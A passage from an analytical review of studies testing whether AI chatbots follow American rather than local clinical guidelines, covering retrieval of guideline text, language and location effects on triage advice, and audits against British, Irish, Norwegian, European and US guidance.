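Some of this improvement may have come from a change of setup, because Bazerbachi and colleagues ran the earlier tests through the companies' programming interfaces but ran the web search and attachment tests on the companies' public chatbot websites. They also slightly overstate the result in their abstract, writing that full texts brought accuracy above 90% for all models. Across American and other guidelines combined, accuracy was 95% for GPT-o3, exactly 90% for DeepSeek and 87% for Mistral.

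Search helped much less in the Google study. The table shows average adherence across the seven Gemini models. The percentages in the top two rows are derived from differences that Bergamaschi and colleagues report.

| What the model received | American cases | International cases | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case and country | about 69% | about 58% | 11.1 |
| Case, country and web search | about 69% | about 62% | 6.5 |
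| Case, country and the right edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 |

Part of the difference probably comes from how each team set up the search. Bazerbachi and colleagues named the guideline to look for, whereas the Gemini models were given only the patient's details and the country. The Gemini models wrote all their queries at once, received the top two Google results for each, and could not search again if those results were unhelpful. According to the Gemini study, such a search can miss recent revisions or bring up competing American and older sources.

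Giving models the full monograph from the right edition raised International adherence by 18.9 points and closed most of the gap for most of the five Flash models. When a model received the American edition for an International case, or the reverse, it scored lower than it did with no text. A hospital that connects a chatbot to a library of guidelines therefore needs to make sure the chatbot retrieves the right country's documents.

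The drop also shows that the models were not already giving American advice in every International case. If they had been, the American edition could hardly have lowered their scores.

Even with the right text, neither team's models adhered to it perfectly, perhaps partly because the documents were long. In Google's separate benchmark of 3,200 cases from the American edition, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.4% with the whole monograph and 96.2% with only the relevant section. The regional test used whole monographs, so shorter extracts might have improved its scores too. Bazerbachi and colleagues suspect a similar problem with long documents, and add that the chatbot websites may have misread some PDFs.

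Up-to-date text can also correct errors unrelated to the country. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote another 630 cases about American recommendations that had recently changed. Adherence averaged 70.9% without help, and the current monograph raised it by 15 points. One case describes a 57-year-old American man with stage 1 hypertension and an 8.4% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The 2025 guideline lowered the threshold for prescribing a drug from 10% to 7.5%, so a model that tells him to wait may be following old American advice rather than European advice.

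### Where the preference might come from

Both teams recorded how models answered, but neither examined the training text or compared a model before and after a particular stage of training. Their explanations of the cause are therefore inferences from the answers and from other people's research.

Bazerbachi and colleagues think the main cause is the volume of American text, but the evidence they cite is the share of English in the training text. If the amount of English were decisive, the models should have followed British and Canadian guidelines more closely than French ones. The imaging study could have been an early test of this, but its main results combine all the non-American guidelines.

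In a study of antibiotics, *GP or ChatGPT?*, Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 24 cases from general practice and compared the answers with national guidelines. When the prompt named the country, ChatGPT cited the correct guideline in 96% of British cases, 8% of Irish ones and 13% of Norwegian ones. The Irish guidelines are in English and available online, so something other than language must explain the gap between the British and Irish results. The reason may be that far more web pages, textbooks and articles discuss the British guidelines than the Irish ones.

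Nguyen and colleagues, too, suspect that the models learned mostly from American information, because accuracy was highest against the American guidelines. This was true of every model but one of the six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 92% across all the measures for Britain and 85% for the United States. The team did not specifically choose cases where the countries' guidelines disagree, so a low score shows that a model's answers did not match a country's guidelines, but not whether they followed the American ones instead.

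The American references in lung cancer guidelines were counted, but the French team only inferred that they are linked to the training text and, through it, to recommendations about brain imaging.

The role of human raters is the least certain of the proposed causes. A researcher could measure it by testing a model on conflicting guidelines when it has only learned to predict text, and again after raters' judgments have shaped its answers. A rise in American answers would suggest that raters contribute to the preference. If the preference were just as strong in the first test, the training text would be the more likely source.

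American raters could still be the source of the preference, even though the French and Chinese models shared it. Those models' developers could have trained them on answers written by American models, which might have passed on the raters' preferences. The developer's own choices may also matter. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports that GPT-5 was better than three Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models) at naming the titles of guidelines from most regions, but not those from mainland China.

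The French team suggests that MedGemma's preference for American guidelines comes from Google specializing the model mainly on American medical text, including a large collection called MIMIC. This is plausible, but MedGemma also differs from the other three models in size and in how Google built it. The team would have needed to test the general model that MedGemma is based on to find out whether the medical training added to the preference.

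The best causal evidence comes from the experiments with search and supplied text, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect on the answers. In the Google study, search improved International answers but not American ones. Bergamaschi and colleagues think this is probably because the models had already learned American medicine better. The large gains from supplying the right edition fit that explanation. They show that models can often apply a non-American recommendation when given the text, so at least part of the problem is that they haven't learned it or don't recall it.

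That does not explain why the knowledge is missing. Researchers could study this more easily with a model whose training text is public, because they could count how often each country's recommendation appears in the text and check whether the counts predict the model's answers.

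## Whether location or language changes the advice

Suppose a woman from Milan falls ill on holiday in London and asks a chatbot in Italian what to do. Her language suggests Italy, but her internet connection places her in Britain, although the model receives that location only if the app passes it on. She could also write "I'm in London", or ask what NICE recommends.

If a prompt names a guideline, the model only has to recall the recommendation. If it names a country instead, the model must also identify the guideline that doctors there follow. If the only signal is the language, the model must first infer the country, and several countries may share that language. When changing the language doesn't change the advice, the model may not have connected the language with a country, or it may have too little information about medicine in that country.

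### One patient in six languages

Wong's triage experiment shows how much language can matter. The message described a 38-year-old with a two-week headache that painkillers did not relieve, worsening blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional visual spots. These symptoms could indicate a tension headache or dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong chose an ambiguous case so that context could change the decision.

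Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model released in May 2026, received the message in English, Spanish, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Arabic. Wong wrote each version by hand to sound natural in its language. The instructions, always in English, asked the model to rate the severity from 1 to 10, choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care, and give its reasons. Each condition ran 30 times, for 450 calls in all.

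In one set of runs, Wong added a sentence to the message, in the same language, telling the model to assume the patient was in the United States. The table shows how often the model recommended the emergency room.

| Language | No location | US location stated | Average severity, no location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% | 7.7 |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% | 8.0 |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% | 8.0 |
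| Spanish | 13% | 70% | 7.8 |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% | 8.0 |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% | 8.0 |

When the prompt gave no location, the model rated the symptoms as almost equally severe in every language, but where it sent the patient varied by language. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 48% for English and Arabic, and from 0% to 11% for Hindi and Japanese, so that gap is probably not due to chance. Chinese and Spanish fall in between, and 30 runs are too few to distinguish them from either pair.

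Wong then kept the message in English but changed the patient's location. The emergency-room rate fell from 30% to 7% when the patient was in Tokyo and to zero when the patient was in Mumbai.

In a final test, the model translated the Japanese message into English before assessing it. The rate rose from 0% to 37%, close to the original English result. If the Japanese message had described milder symptoms, the rate should have stayed low after translation.

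### Where language fails to stand in for country

The results for Japan and India fit Wong's account, in which the model infers the patient's country from the language of the message. The Japanese message and the English message about a patient in Tokyo both produced low rates of emergency room advice, and the model never gave that advice in response to the Hindi message or the English one about Mumbai. Stating a US location made little difference in English, as expected if the model already assumed an American patient.

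The other results with a US location are harder to reconcile with the account. If language mattered only because it suggested a country, stating the country should have made the rates of emergency room advice more similar across the six languages, but they spread out, from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. Without a location, English had tied for the highest rate. In the other five languages, the advice with a US location was to go to the emergency room in 113 of 150 runs, or 75%.

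So language had some effect beyond the country it suggested. A message in Chinese about a patient in the United States might suggest a visitor or recent immigrant with no regular doctor, for whom the emergency room is the easiest way to get care. Or the added sentence might have more effect when it contradicts what the language suggests. Wong's data cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and neither explains why Japanese rose only to 47%.

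Arabic is also a problem for the account because people speak it in more than twenty countries with very different health systems, and Wong does not say which country's habits would produce the same rate as English.

The model's written reasons never mentioned geography, so it is only a hypothesis that the model inferred a country from the language. Japanese health pages may advise readers to see a doctor more often than English ones do, and the model could reproduce that pattern without inferring where the patient is. A fuller experiment would pair each of the six languages with each of six stated countries. If language matters only because it suggests a country, all six languages should give similar rates once the country is fixed.

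The English result is also weaker evidence of an American default than it appears, because Wong did not test an English message about a patient in London, Lagos or Sydney. The answers to the unlabelled English message could reflect American practice, British practice or a mixture. Even when the English message stated the United States as the location, the model recommended a doctor's appointment or self-care in 60% of runs. Wong also did not compare the answers with any American or Japanese guideline for these symptoms. The experiment shows that advice changes with language and location, but not that the model follows an American guideline over a conflicting one.

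The experiment used one case, one model and one wording per language. Repeating a message 30 times measures how consistently the model answers that message, not how it would answer 30 different patients. No clinician or independent native speaker checked that the six versions were equivalent.

Wong also had no clinicians assess the case, so the study can't show which rate is right. If these symptoms need a same-day examination in any country, the Japanese and Hindi answers could be dangerous and the English ones not much better. A "doctor's appointment" might mean this afternoon or next month. The model labelled each case as an emergency, urgent or routine, which would help settle this, but the published tables omit those labels.

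### Colorectal screening advice in four countries

*Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (2025) varied the location from which ChatGPT-4.5 was asked about colorectal cancer screening. Four surgeons and researchers submitted 54 invented cases from Hamilton in Canada, London, Verona in Italy and Cluj-Napoca in Romania. The cases varied in age and family history, and the questions covered who needs screening, what to do about a positive result and when to repeat the test. The prompts named no medical society, and each case started a new chat.

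| Query sent from | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 34 | 15 | 5 | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 17 | 7 | 56% |
| Canada | 27 | 23 | 4 | 50% |
| Romania | 22 | 32 | 0 | 41% |

(The numbers of incorrect answers follow from subtracting the other two columns from 54.)

An answer counted as correct only if it fully agreed with the standard for that country. The team judged the Canadian answers against North American guidelines. Italy and Romania had no national guideline that covered every case, so two colorectal surgeons in each country judged the answers by accepted local practice. ChatGPT could have given the same answer in Verona and Cluj-Napoca and received different marks. The ranking also depends on how one counts partly correct answers, because Romania had the fewest fully correct answers but was the only country with no incorrect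 ones.

The scores therefore don't establish that ChatGPT tailored its advice to the sender's location. The team did not report in the methods section whether the chatbot had access to that location. Comparing the four sets of answers directly, before anyone scored them, would have shown whether they differed. The team would also have needed to repeat each query several times from each city, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question by chance.

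The comparison between languages is easier to interpret because the place and the standard stayed the same. When asked from Verona, ChatGPT gave 34 correct answers in English and 35 in Italian. When asked from Cluj-Napoca, it gave 22 in both English and Romanian. These results show almost no effect of language, although according to the abstract, performance varies "by country and language".

The study provides little evidence about an American default because it had no American arm and the team did not check whether the wrong answers matched American advice. In one error, ChatGPT recommended yearly screening for a 65-year-old who had already had a polyp removed, when the local guidelines called for a three-year interval. That error could as easily come from a tendency to recommend too much testing as from an American default. Canada ranked third, although its standard was North American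 and a strong preference for American guidelines might have been expected to help there. The differences in scoring make that ranking too weak to count as evidence against the default.

### Why French barely changed the imaging advice

Language had little effect in Bazerbachi and colleagues' imaging study either, where the three main models chose the American guideline almost as often in French as in English.

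Difficulty understanding French is an unlikely explanation. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, gave 180 short patient cases to five models in English and French. Two physicians scored each diagnosis and the reasoning behind it on an 18-point scale. OpenAI's o3 scored about the same in both languages, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.37 points lower in French. The imaging study also tested both of these models. The largest drop, 0.91 points, was for Llama-3.1-405B, an older model from Meta. The scale left little room to detect a drop for o3, whose median score was the maximum in both languages. But a model that diagnoses patients this well in French can presumably understand a French question about a brain scan.

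Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation. A French prompt might indicate that the patient is in France, but this helps only if the model has learned what the French guideline recommends. The imaging models usually failed to follow a non-American guideline even when instructed to use it by name, so a French prompt is unlikely to do better. The idea that people in Japan usually start at a clinic probably appears in many kinds of text, including travel advice, whereas a French rule about which scan can confirm brain death may appear in only a few specialist documents.

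A model could also have learned both countries' recommendations without learning which belongs to which country. *MAPLE* (2026) tested a way to teach such connections by training some small models on news articles alone and others on the same articles with their web address, country and continent attached. The second group was better at changing its answers when the stated place changed, and the web address alone provided most of the benefit. Nobody knows whether the method would work for medical guidelines, where the differences can be much subtler than in news.

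The triage answer was also easier to change, because Wong deliberately chose symptoms on the border between needing emergency care and needing an ordinary appointment. The choice between two scans may not have been as close.

The two studies also used different models and languages. Wong did not test French, and the Arabic result shows that switching from English doesn't always change the advice. French is also an official language in Canada, Belgium and Senegal, so it points to France less clearly than Japanese points to Japan.

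A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the same model the imaging and triage cases in English and French, with each version naming France, the United States or no country. Half of the prompts would also include the text of the relevant French guideline.

- If the model knows the French recommendation but does not infer France from the language, stating the country should produce more French answers.

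- If the model lacks the knowledge, stating France should do little, while supplying the guideline should do a great deal.

- If the triage case was simply easier to tip, borderline imaging cases should also change with the language, and clear-cut triage cases should not.

The Google study provides some evidence that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. Bergamaschi and colleagues named the country in every prompt, yet the International scores still rose when the models also received the right edition. The researchers did not vary the language.

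### Side effects of naming a place

Stating the country can also change parts of an answer that should stay the same. *Does Country Matter?* (2026) tested this in screening for chronic kidney disease by giving models the same patient details and changing only the country. The number of people with the disease that the models correctly identified varied by country, while predictions for people without it remained mostly stable. Qwen3, a Chinese model, varied more than the French model Mistral.

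Location can reasonably have some effect on a diagnosis, because a disease may be more common in one country than another. But the researchers suspect that the models were responding to associations with the country's name rather than to real medical patterns, although their experiment could not identify the cause. If they are right, a developer who adds "the patient is in Brazil" to get Brazilian treatment advice might also change which patients the model recognizes as ill.

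Models can also mention a user's location when it is irrelevant. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five models general requests along with a user's country. When asked for a metaphor about time, Qwen3-8B wrote about the tide in Kiribati because the user profile named that country. Llama 3.1-8B mentioned the user's location in 0.04% of its answers when it had no location information, and in 31.7% when both the system prompt and a user profile named the country.

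The profile still had an effect when Col and Chan replaced the country with "Unknown". Llama's rate was between 0.48% and 2.86%, depending on where the word appeared. Some models treated "Unknown" as a real place and wrote about its "locals". An app that doesn't know the user's country should therefore probably leave the field out.

None of Col and Chan's requests was medical, and they counted only explicit references to a place. An unnecessary mention of Kiribati is also much less harmful than a missed diagnosis of kidney disease. Still, their results suggest that models overuse location when the prompt does not explain whether to use it. Wong's proposed wording partly addresses this by telling the model to apply the stated country's health-care norms. A developer could add that the location should not affect the assessment of symptoms, though neither paper tested such an instruction.

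### Languages that cross borders

People disagree about whether language should influence medical advice at all. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether advice should depend on scientific knowledge and not on language, or should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language.

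At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country chose cultural adaptation. Among medical professionals, 57% in the United States, 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany chose it. However, the survey did not cleanly separate language from location, so neither option well describes a doctor who would apply British thresholds to every patient in Britain, whatever language the patient wrote in.

Bui and colleagues warn against assuming that the language of a question reliably shows where it comes from. A question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. German is a better guide in at least one case, because the German-speaking countries share a method for estimating fracture risk in people with osteoporosis. Their method uses about 50 variables besides bone density, sex and age, while the American method combines bone density with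 a tool that has about ten.

English is probably the worst guide to a patient's location. Most American patients speak it, but so do patients in Britain, Australia and Nigeria, and many people elsewhere use it with chatbots. In Wong's experiment, the answers to an English message with no location recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs, but never did when the same message mentioned Mumbai. If Wong's interpretation is right, an English speaker in Mumbai who doesn't mention the city would get advice meant for somewhere else.

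Migrants have the opposite problem. For a Hindi speaker in San Francisco, adding one sentence about location raised the emergency-room rate from 0% to 73%. The rate in English for a patient in the United States was 40%, so clinicians would need to judge whether 73% is better care or an overcorrection. Still, the large change shows that the advice can depend heavily on information a worried patient may not think to include.

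Tests in more languages do not necessarily reveal these errors. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 28,800 medical questions and other tasks in 15 languages, including Hausa, Nepali and Swahili. Its sources are health pages from MedlinePlus, a service of the US National Library of Medicine, and documents from the US drug regulator. It can show whether a model gives worse information to Hausa speakers than to English speakers. But where American and Nigerian recommendations differ, it has no Nigerian standard for judging the answer.

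*Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) uses ClinicalBr, a collection of real Brazilian case reports in Portuguese and English. Because each case appears in both languages, researchers can change the language while keeping the same Brazilian patient. They could also test the effect of location by adding versions that remove the country or replace it with the United States.

### Asking where the patient is

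Wong suggests that when a chatbot doesn't know the user's location, it should ask, "Where are you currently located?" before giving advice. This would help migrants, travellers and English speakers outside the United States, because the model would not have to guess their location from their language. Wong tested the effect of stating a location but not of asking for it, so it is unclear how often users would answer or how much the advice would improve.

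A model should not begin every conversation by asking which country the user is in. A person with crushing chest pain should be told at once to call the local emergency number, and the country makes no difference to an explanation of how vaccines work. The question is most useful when the next step depends on the answer, as it does for a blood pressure of 134/84.

Asking users where they are can also produce the wrong location for medical advice. A tourist in Tokyo with a sudden headache needs care in Tokyo, but should probably discuss long-term blood pressure treatment with a doctor at home. A man in Dubai may be asking about his mother in Kerala. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, examined 15,555 real health conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Depending on the country, between 46% and 64% were about the user's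 own health. The rest were about someone else or did not make clear whose health they concerned. It would be safer to ask where the patient is and where they expect to receive treatment. Apps that detect location automatically have the same problem, since they detect the user's location, which may not be the patient's.

Some developers already include a question about the country in their test material. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* used a model to write conversations between patients and doctors, and instructed it to ask for the country when the guideline doesn't specify one and the conversation depends on it. This shows what the researchers consider good practice, but not whether chatbots ask without being told to.

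Asking users where they are would work best if the system used the answer to choose which guideline to retrieve, because the model still needs the local recommendation.

Knowing a user's country may not be enough to give safe advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a language model rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers, first on their own and then with a profile of the user drawn from earlier conversations. The profile could include illnesses, family circumstances and finances. When the profile was added, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of those that had seemed safe no longer did. No clinicians checked the ratings, and the researchers did not test location separately. Still, a patient in Lagos who cannot afford a scan needs different advice from one who can, even though the same national guideline applies to both.

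A chatbot with memory could use details from earlier conversations instead of asking again. Location is risky to reuse, because a user who mentioned Milan last month may now be in London.

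## Chatbots tested against national guidelines outside the United States

Researchers often audit a chatbot by turning a guideline's recommendations into questions and counting how many of the chatbot's answers agree with them. A low score shows that the answers often differ from the guideline, but not whether the chatbot gives American advice instead.

A model's score against a national guideline doesn't show whether the model defaults to American recommendations. Suppose a model answers 100 questions based on NICE guidelines and scores 60%. If 30 of the 40 answers that don't match NICE match a conflicting American recommendation, the model probably has an American default. If only 5 do, and the rest are vague, incomplete or wrong in every country, most of its errors have another cause.

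An audit is evidence of an American default only if the researchers compared the model's wrong answers with the American guideline, or scored the model against that guideline on the same cases. The second check is weaker, because a model can do worse on British questions without giving American answers to them, but it does show whether the model scores as badly against the American guideline as against the national one.

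High scores are just as hard to interpret. In *Multidimensional Evaluation of Guideline-Based Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses in Traditional Chinese*, two models answered all 17 questions about Ménière's disease, an inner-ear disorder, in line with the guideline, and a third answered 16. If other countries' guidelines recommend the same care, the models would have scored just as well whichever country's guideline they had learned.

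### Recognizing a guideline and following it

In March 2026, *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* presented CPGBench, by far the largest of these audits. Researchers from Microsoft Research Asia and several Chinese universities collected 3,418 guidelines published since 2015. The guidelines came from the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, Australia, Japan, mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and from the World Health Organization and a European society for gut disorders.

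GPT-4o extracted 32,155 recommendations from these documents. For each one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in English, German or Chinese in which a simulated doctor applied the recommendation to a simulated patient. The team then used each conversation in two ways:

- For the detection test, a model read the whole conversation, listed the guideline recommendations in it and gave the titles of the documents they came from.

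- For the adherence test, the team cut the conversation just before the doctor applied the recommendation, and the model wrote the next reply. Adherence is the share of replies that GPT-4o judged to cover the key content of the recommendation or to be consistent with it.

The table shows the results for six of the eight models.

| Model | Recognized the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
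|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 30% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 13% | 50% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71% | 5% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 8% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 8% | 42% |
| Llama3-8B | 79% | 5% | 22% |

Recognizing a recommendation is easier than following it because the recommendation is already in the text, whereas a model that follows it has to produce the advice itself. A model could pass the recognition task by processing the text accurately, even if the guideline was not in its training data, although the researchers treat the task as a test of knowledge.

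GPT-5 followed about twice as many recommendations as it could attribute to a guideline. This supports the imaging study's suggestion that models can learn what doctors do without learning which body recommends it.

The CPGBench team reports its regional results mostly in charts and broad descriptions. Every model recognized more than half of the recommendations from each source, but adherence was lower than recognition for every source. Most models were better at naming guidelines from Britain, the United States and the World Health Organization than others. No model correctly named more than 60% of the guidelines from any source, and four of the eight could not name any from the European society.

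British guidelines are among the easiest for models to name, which suggests that models are not familiar only with American ones. Publication in English can't fully explain this, since Canada and Australia are not in the leading group.

The researchers suggest that GPT-5's lead in naming guidelines did not extend to mainland China because Chinese developers may have optimized their models for Chinese guidelines. However, a model that can name a guideline does not necessarily follow its advice. DeepSeek-R1 gave American answers in the imaging study, but none of those cases involved a Chinese guideline, so they don't show whether it would favor one. A Chinese model might follow Chinese guidelines for a patient in Beijing and still give American advice to a patient in Lyon.

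The mix of medical topics also differs between sources, so a regional gap in adherence could come from the topics rather than the country. Preventive medicine, the specialty in which models were most likely to follow guidelines, makes up 45% of the World Health Organization's recommendations, while most of the Australian recommendations concern internal medicine. Japan supplies only 1.8% of the recommendations, or about 580, and none of the conversations are in Japanese.

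CPGBench cannot show whether the models' misses followed American guidance, because the team compared each reply only with the recommendation behind the conversation. Many misses may be omissions. In one example from the grading instructions, the guideline recommends diabetes screening every three years from age 30 for adults with Down syndrome. The reply proposes some blood tests and a routine examination. It scores zero because it leaves out the recommendation, although nothing in the reply conflicts with it.

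The grading can also be too generous. When a guideline advises against a treatment, a reply that never mentions the treatment can count as adherent. GPT-4o received credit for suggesting immunotherapy in general when the British guidance recommended a specific drug, tebentafusp. Clinicians and medical students checked 600 adherence scores. Their agreement with the grader was substantial, but that calculation excludes the replies they considered partial matches, about 44% of the sample.

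Some conversations may not have indicated which country's guideline the tested model should apply. The researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to tailor each conversation to the guideline's country, but they did not require the patient to mention the country. If the opening lines gave no clue, a model that replied with another country's advice lacked the information to choose the right guideline.

### Antibiotic advice in four countries

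In an antibiotic study published in the *Journal of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy*, Nguyen and colleagues compared each part of a model's answer with the national guidelines of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Norway. Most audits lack the American comparison. The 24 cases included sore throats, urinary infections, acne and dental infections, and 12 called for an antibiotic.

All prompts were in English. They named the country for Britain, Ireland and Norway but named no country for the American comparison. This table gives the average share of correct answers across the six models, calculated from each model's results.

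| Part of the answer | United States (no country named) | Britain | Ireland | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Whether to prescribe an antibiotic | 97% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Which antibiotic | 85% | 71% | 83% | 56% |
| Dose and duration | 40% | 31% | 18% | 6% |
| Correct guideline cited | 73% | 60% | 20% | 8% |

The models were about equally good for every country at diagnosing the infections and deciding whether to prescribe. Their performance varied more on the details of the prescription, which national committees set partly from local data on drug-resistant bacteria. They did worst on these details against the Norwegian guideline.

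The Irish results show why a wrong citation should not count as wrong treatment. The models chose the right drug almost as often for Ireland as for the United States, although they cited the Irish guideline in only a fifth of cases. The researchers point out that the choice of antibiotic is relatively similar across countries. A model can therefore match the Irish recommendation by following another guideline that recommends the same drug.

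The best evidence for an American default is how often the chatbots cited American guidelines when the prompt named no country. ChatGPT cited the correct American guideline in all 24 cases, Mistral in 96% and Claude in 92%, but Copilot did so in only 38% and Llama in 29%. The published results don't compare these answers with the British guideline, so they can't show whether the treatment was also distinctively American.

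The Norwegian citations could provide a second test. The models gave a reference in 99% of Norwegian cases, but only 8% of their citations were correct, and the published tables do not identify the guidelines they cited instead. If most were American, the default would persist even when the prompt named Norway. Another explanation would be needed if most were British or did not exist. The team could find out by counting the references in the answers it already has.

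Four general practitioners, one from each country, answered the same cases. They always cited their own national guideline but chose its recommended drug in only 58% to 92% of cases and its dose and duration in 50% to 75%. Perfect adherence is therefore an unrealistic standard for a chatbot, though a single doctor can't represent a country. The drug and dose percentages are consistent with a total of 12 cases, so one case would change a model's score by about 8 points.

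The pattern also varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right dose and duration in 92% of British cases and 50% of American ones, the opposite of what an American default would produce. ChatGPT scored 25% on the British cases and 75% on the American ones.

### Incomplete and uncertain answers

An answer can fail to meet a guideline without following a different one. Pavone, Innocenzi and colleagues tested ChatGPT 4.0, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 on cervical cancer in *Assessing the Accuracy of Large Language Models on European Guidelines* (2025). Two gynecological cancer specialists wrote 50 questions based on guidelines from the European Society of Gynaecological Oncology (ESGO) and two partner societies. The prompts included an instruction to follow the latest ESGO guidelines.

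The specialists rated each answer from 1 (poor) to 5 (completely accurate). They submitted every question twice and kept the lower score. ChatGPT received the top rating on 42% of questions, Gemini on 30% and DeepSeek on 28%.

Despite those figures, nearly all the answers agreed with the European guideline when the specialists judged agreement as yes or no. ChatGPT scored 100% and the other two models 98%. DeepSeek received the lowest quality rating on 16 questions, but its answer disagreed with the guideline on only one. If both measures are right, most of its poor answers were incomplete or unclear, and few could have come from a conflicting American guideline.

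The two measures are hard to reconcile, however, and Pavone and colleagues describe the models' agreement with the guideline as "relatively low" in their discussion. They single out one dangerous error, in which DeepSeek recommended heated chemotherapy inside the abdomen in a case where ESGO advises against it. The results include no comparison with American guidance. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management*, a later paper on cervical screening, notes that the study did not classify the models' errors by type.

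The models' answers were also inconsistent. When the specialists repeated a question, the quality score changed in 22 of 50 cases for Gemini, 13 for DeepSeek and 12 for ChatGPT.

Models may also fail to match a guideline because they don't give a definite recommendation. *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* compares six chatbots with clinical guidelines on nerve pain that starts in the lower back. The researchers sorted each recommendation into "should do", "could do", "do not" or "uncertain", and counted a chatbot's answer as a match if it fell into the same category as the guidelines' recommendation. Match rates ranged from 33% for Claude and the two ChatGPT versions to 67% for Perplexity.

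On one question where the guideline answer was "do not", one chatbot gave the same answer, two answered "could do" and three gave uncertain answers, which don't follow any recommendation, American or otherwise. On another question, all six chatbots answered "should do" where the guideline answer was only "could do". This might reflect a stricter foreign guideline or a general tendency to recommend more care, and the match rate doesn't show which.

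*Evaluating the quality of ChatGPT-generated medical information on major ophthalmic conditions* tested ChatGPT on five recommendations from each of five eye guidelines, scoring an answer 1 if it matched the recommendation and 0 if it did not. It used NICE guidelines for cataracts, glaucoma, macular degeneration and diabetic eye disease. NICE had no relevant guideline for refractive errors such as short-sightedness, so the study used the American Academy of Ophthalmology's. Each condition was therefore tested against only one body's guideline, which makes it hard to compare ChatGPT's agreement with American and British guidance. A better score on short-sightedness than on glaucoma could simply mean that the questions were easier.

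Some countries have no guideline to test against. Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry*, compared advice in Georgian and English but could find no Georgian guideline on dental antibiotics. Researchers then have to use a standard from elsewhere. An answer that follows American guidelines would look correct against an American standard and might look wrong against a European one, but neither result would show a conflict with Georgian guidance.

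### Departures from American guidance

If models simply reproduced American guidelines, they should do very well when tested against them. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force had on its website in May 2025. The Task Force is a panel that evaluates screening, counseling and preventive drugs.

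GPT-4o turned each recommendation into a question from someone it applied to. For example, a 70-year-old man who has smoked might ask whether he should be screened for a bulge in the main artery of the abdomen. GPT-4.1 mini judged twice whether each reply matched the recommendation, and the main results include only replies on which the two judgments agreed.

In 2025, the 28 models tested matched the Task Force in 55% of cases on average, and the best, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in 67%. In 2026, ten models averaged 68%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 88%. Because the 2025 models averaged 55% against American guidance, a similar score against NICE would not by itself show an American default.

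The improvement probably came from better models, because the scores of the three models tested in both years barely changed. GPT-4.1, for instance, went from 59% to 60%. The Nguyen and Pavone teams used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better against European guidelines too.

Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute most of the mismatches to hedging. They had GPT-4.1 mini sort the replies into four categories, and it classified 98% of the 2025 replies and 85% of the 2026 replies as equivocal or as sending the user elsewhere for more information. This category is so broad that a reply could support breastfeeding counseling, as the Task Force recommends, and still count as equivocal because it told the user to discuss the decision with a clinician.

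The models did worst where the Task Force considered the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against a service. They matched these statements in 28% of cases in 2025 and 41% in 2026, compared with 85% and 93% for the most strongly recommended services. These statements made up 58 of the 142 recommendations. Models could score differently on another country's guideline simply because it contains more or fewer of them.

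The models were also less likely to match advice against a service than the strongest advice in favor of one (83% versus 93% in 2026). If models have trouble telling Americans not to have a test, the same problem may explain some of the excess testing they recommend in Britain or Italy.

Prompt wording had a large effect. GPT-5.5 matched the Task Force in 81% of cases with the standard prompt, which said that the user wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice", and in 96% with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Comparing a British audit with an American one is therefore risky if their prompts were worded differently, even if both used the same model.

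The Task Force study used a language model for every rating and did not compare the ratings with human judgments. Other American organizations also issue advice on prevention, so a reply that departs from the Task Force's recommendations could still follow an American source.

A low score also doesn't rule out an American default. A model might give noncommittal answers to most questions but the American option whenever its answer is definite. The paired comparisons by Bazerbachi and Bergamaschi and their colleagues are better suited to detecting such a default because they use cases in which the guidelines conflict.

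The table sets out what each audit can and cannot establish about national guidelines.

| Audit | American comparison | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPGBench | American guidelines included, but with different questions | Models recognize more recommendations than they follow | Whether the misses follow American guidance |
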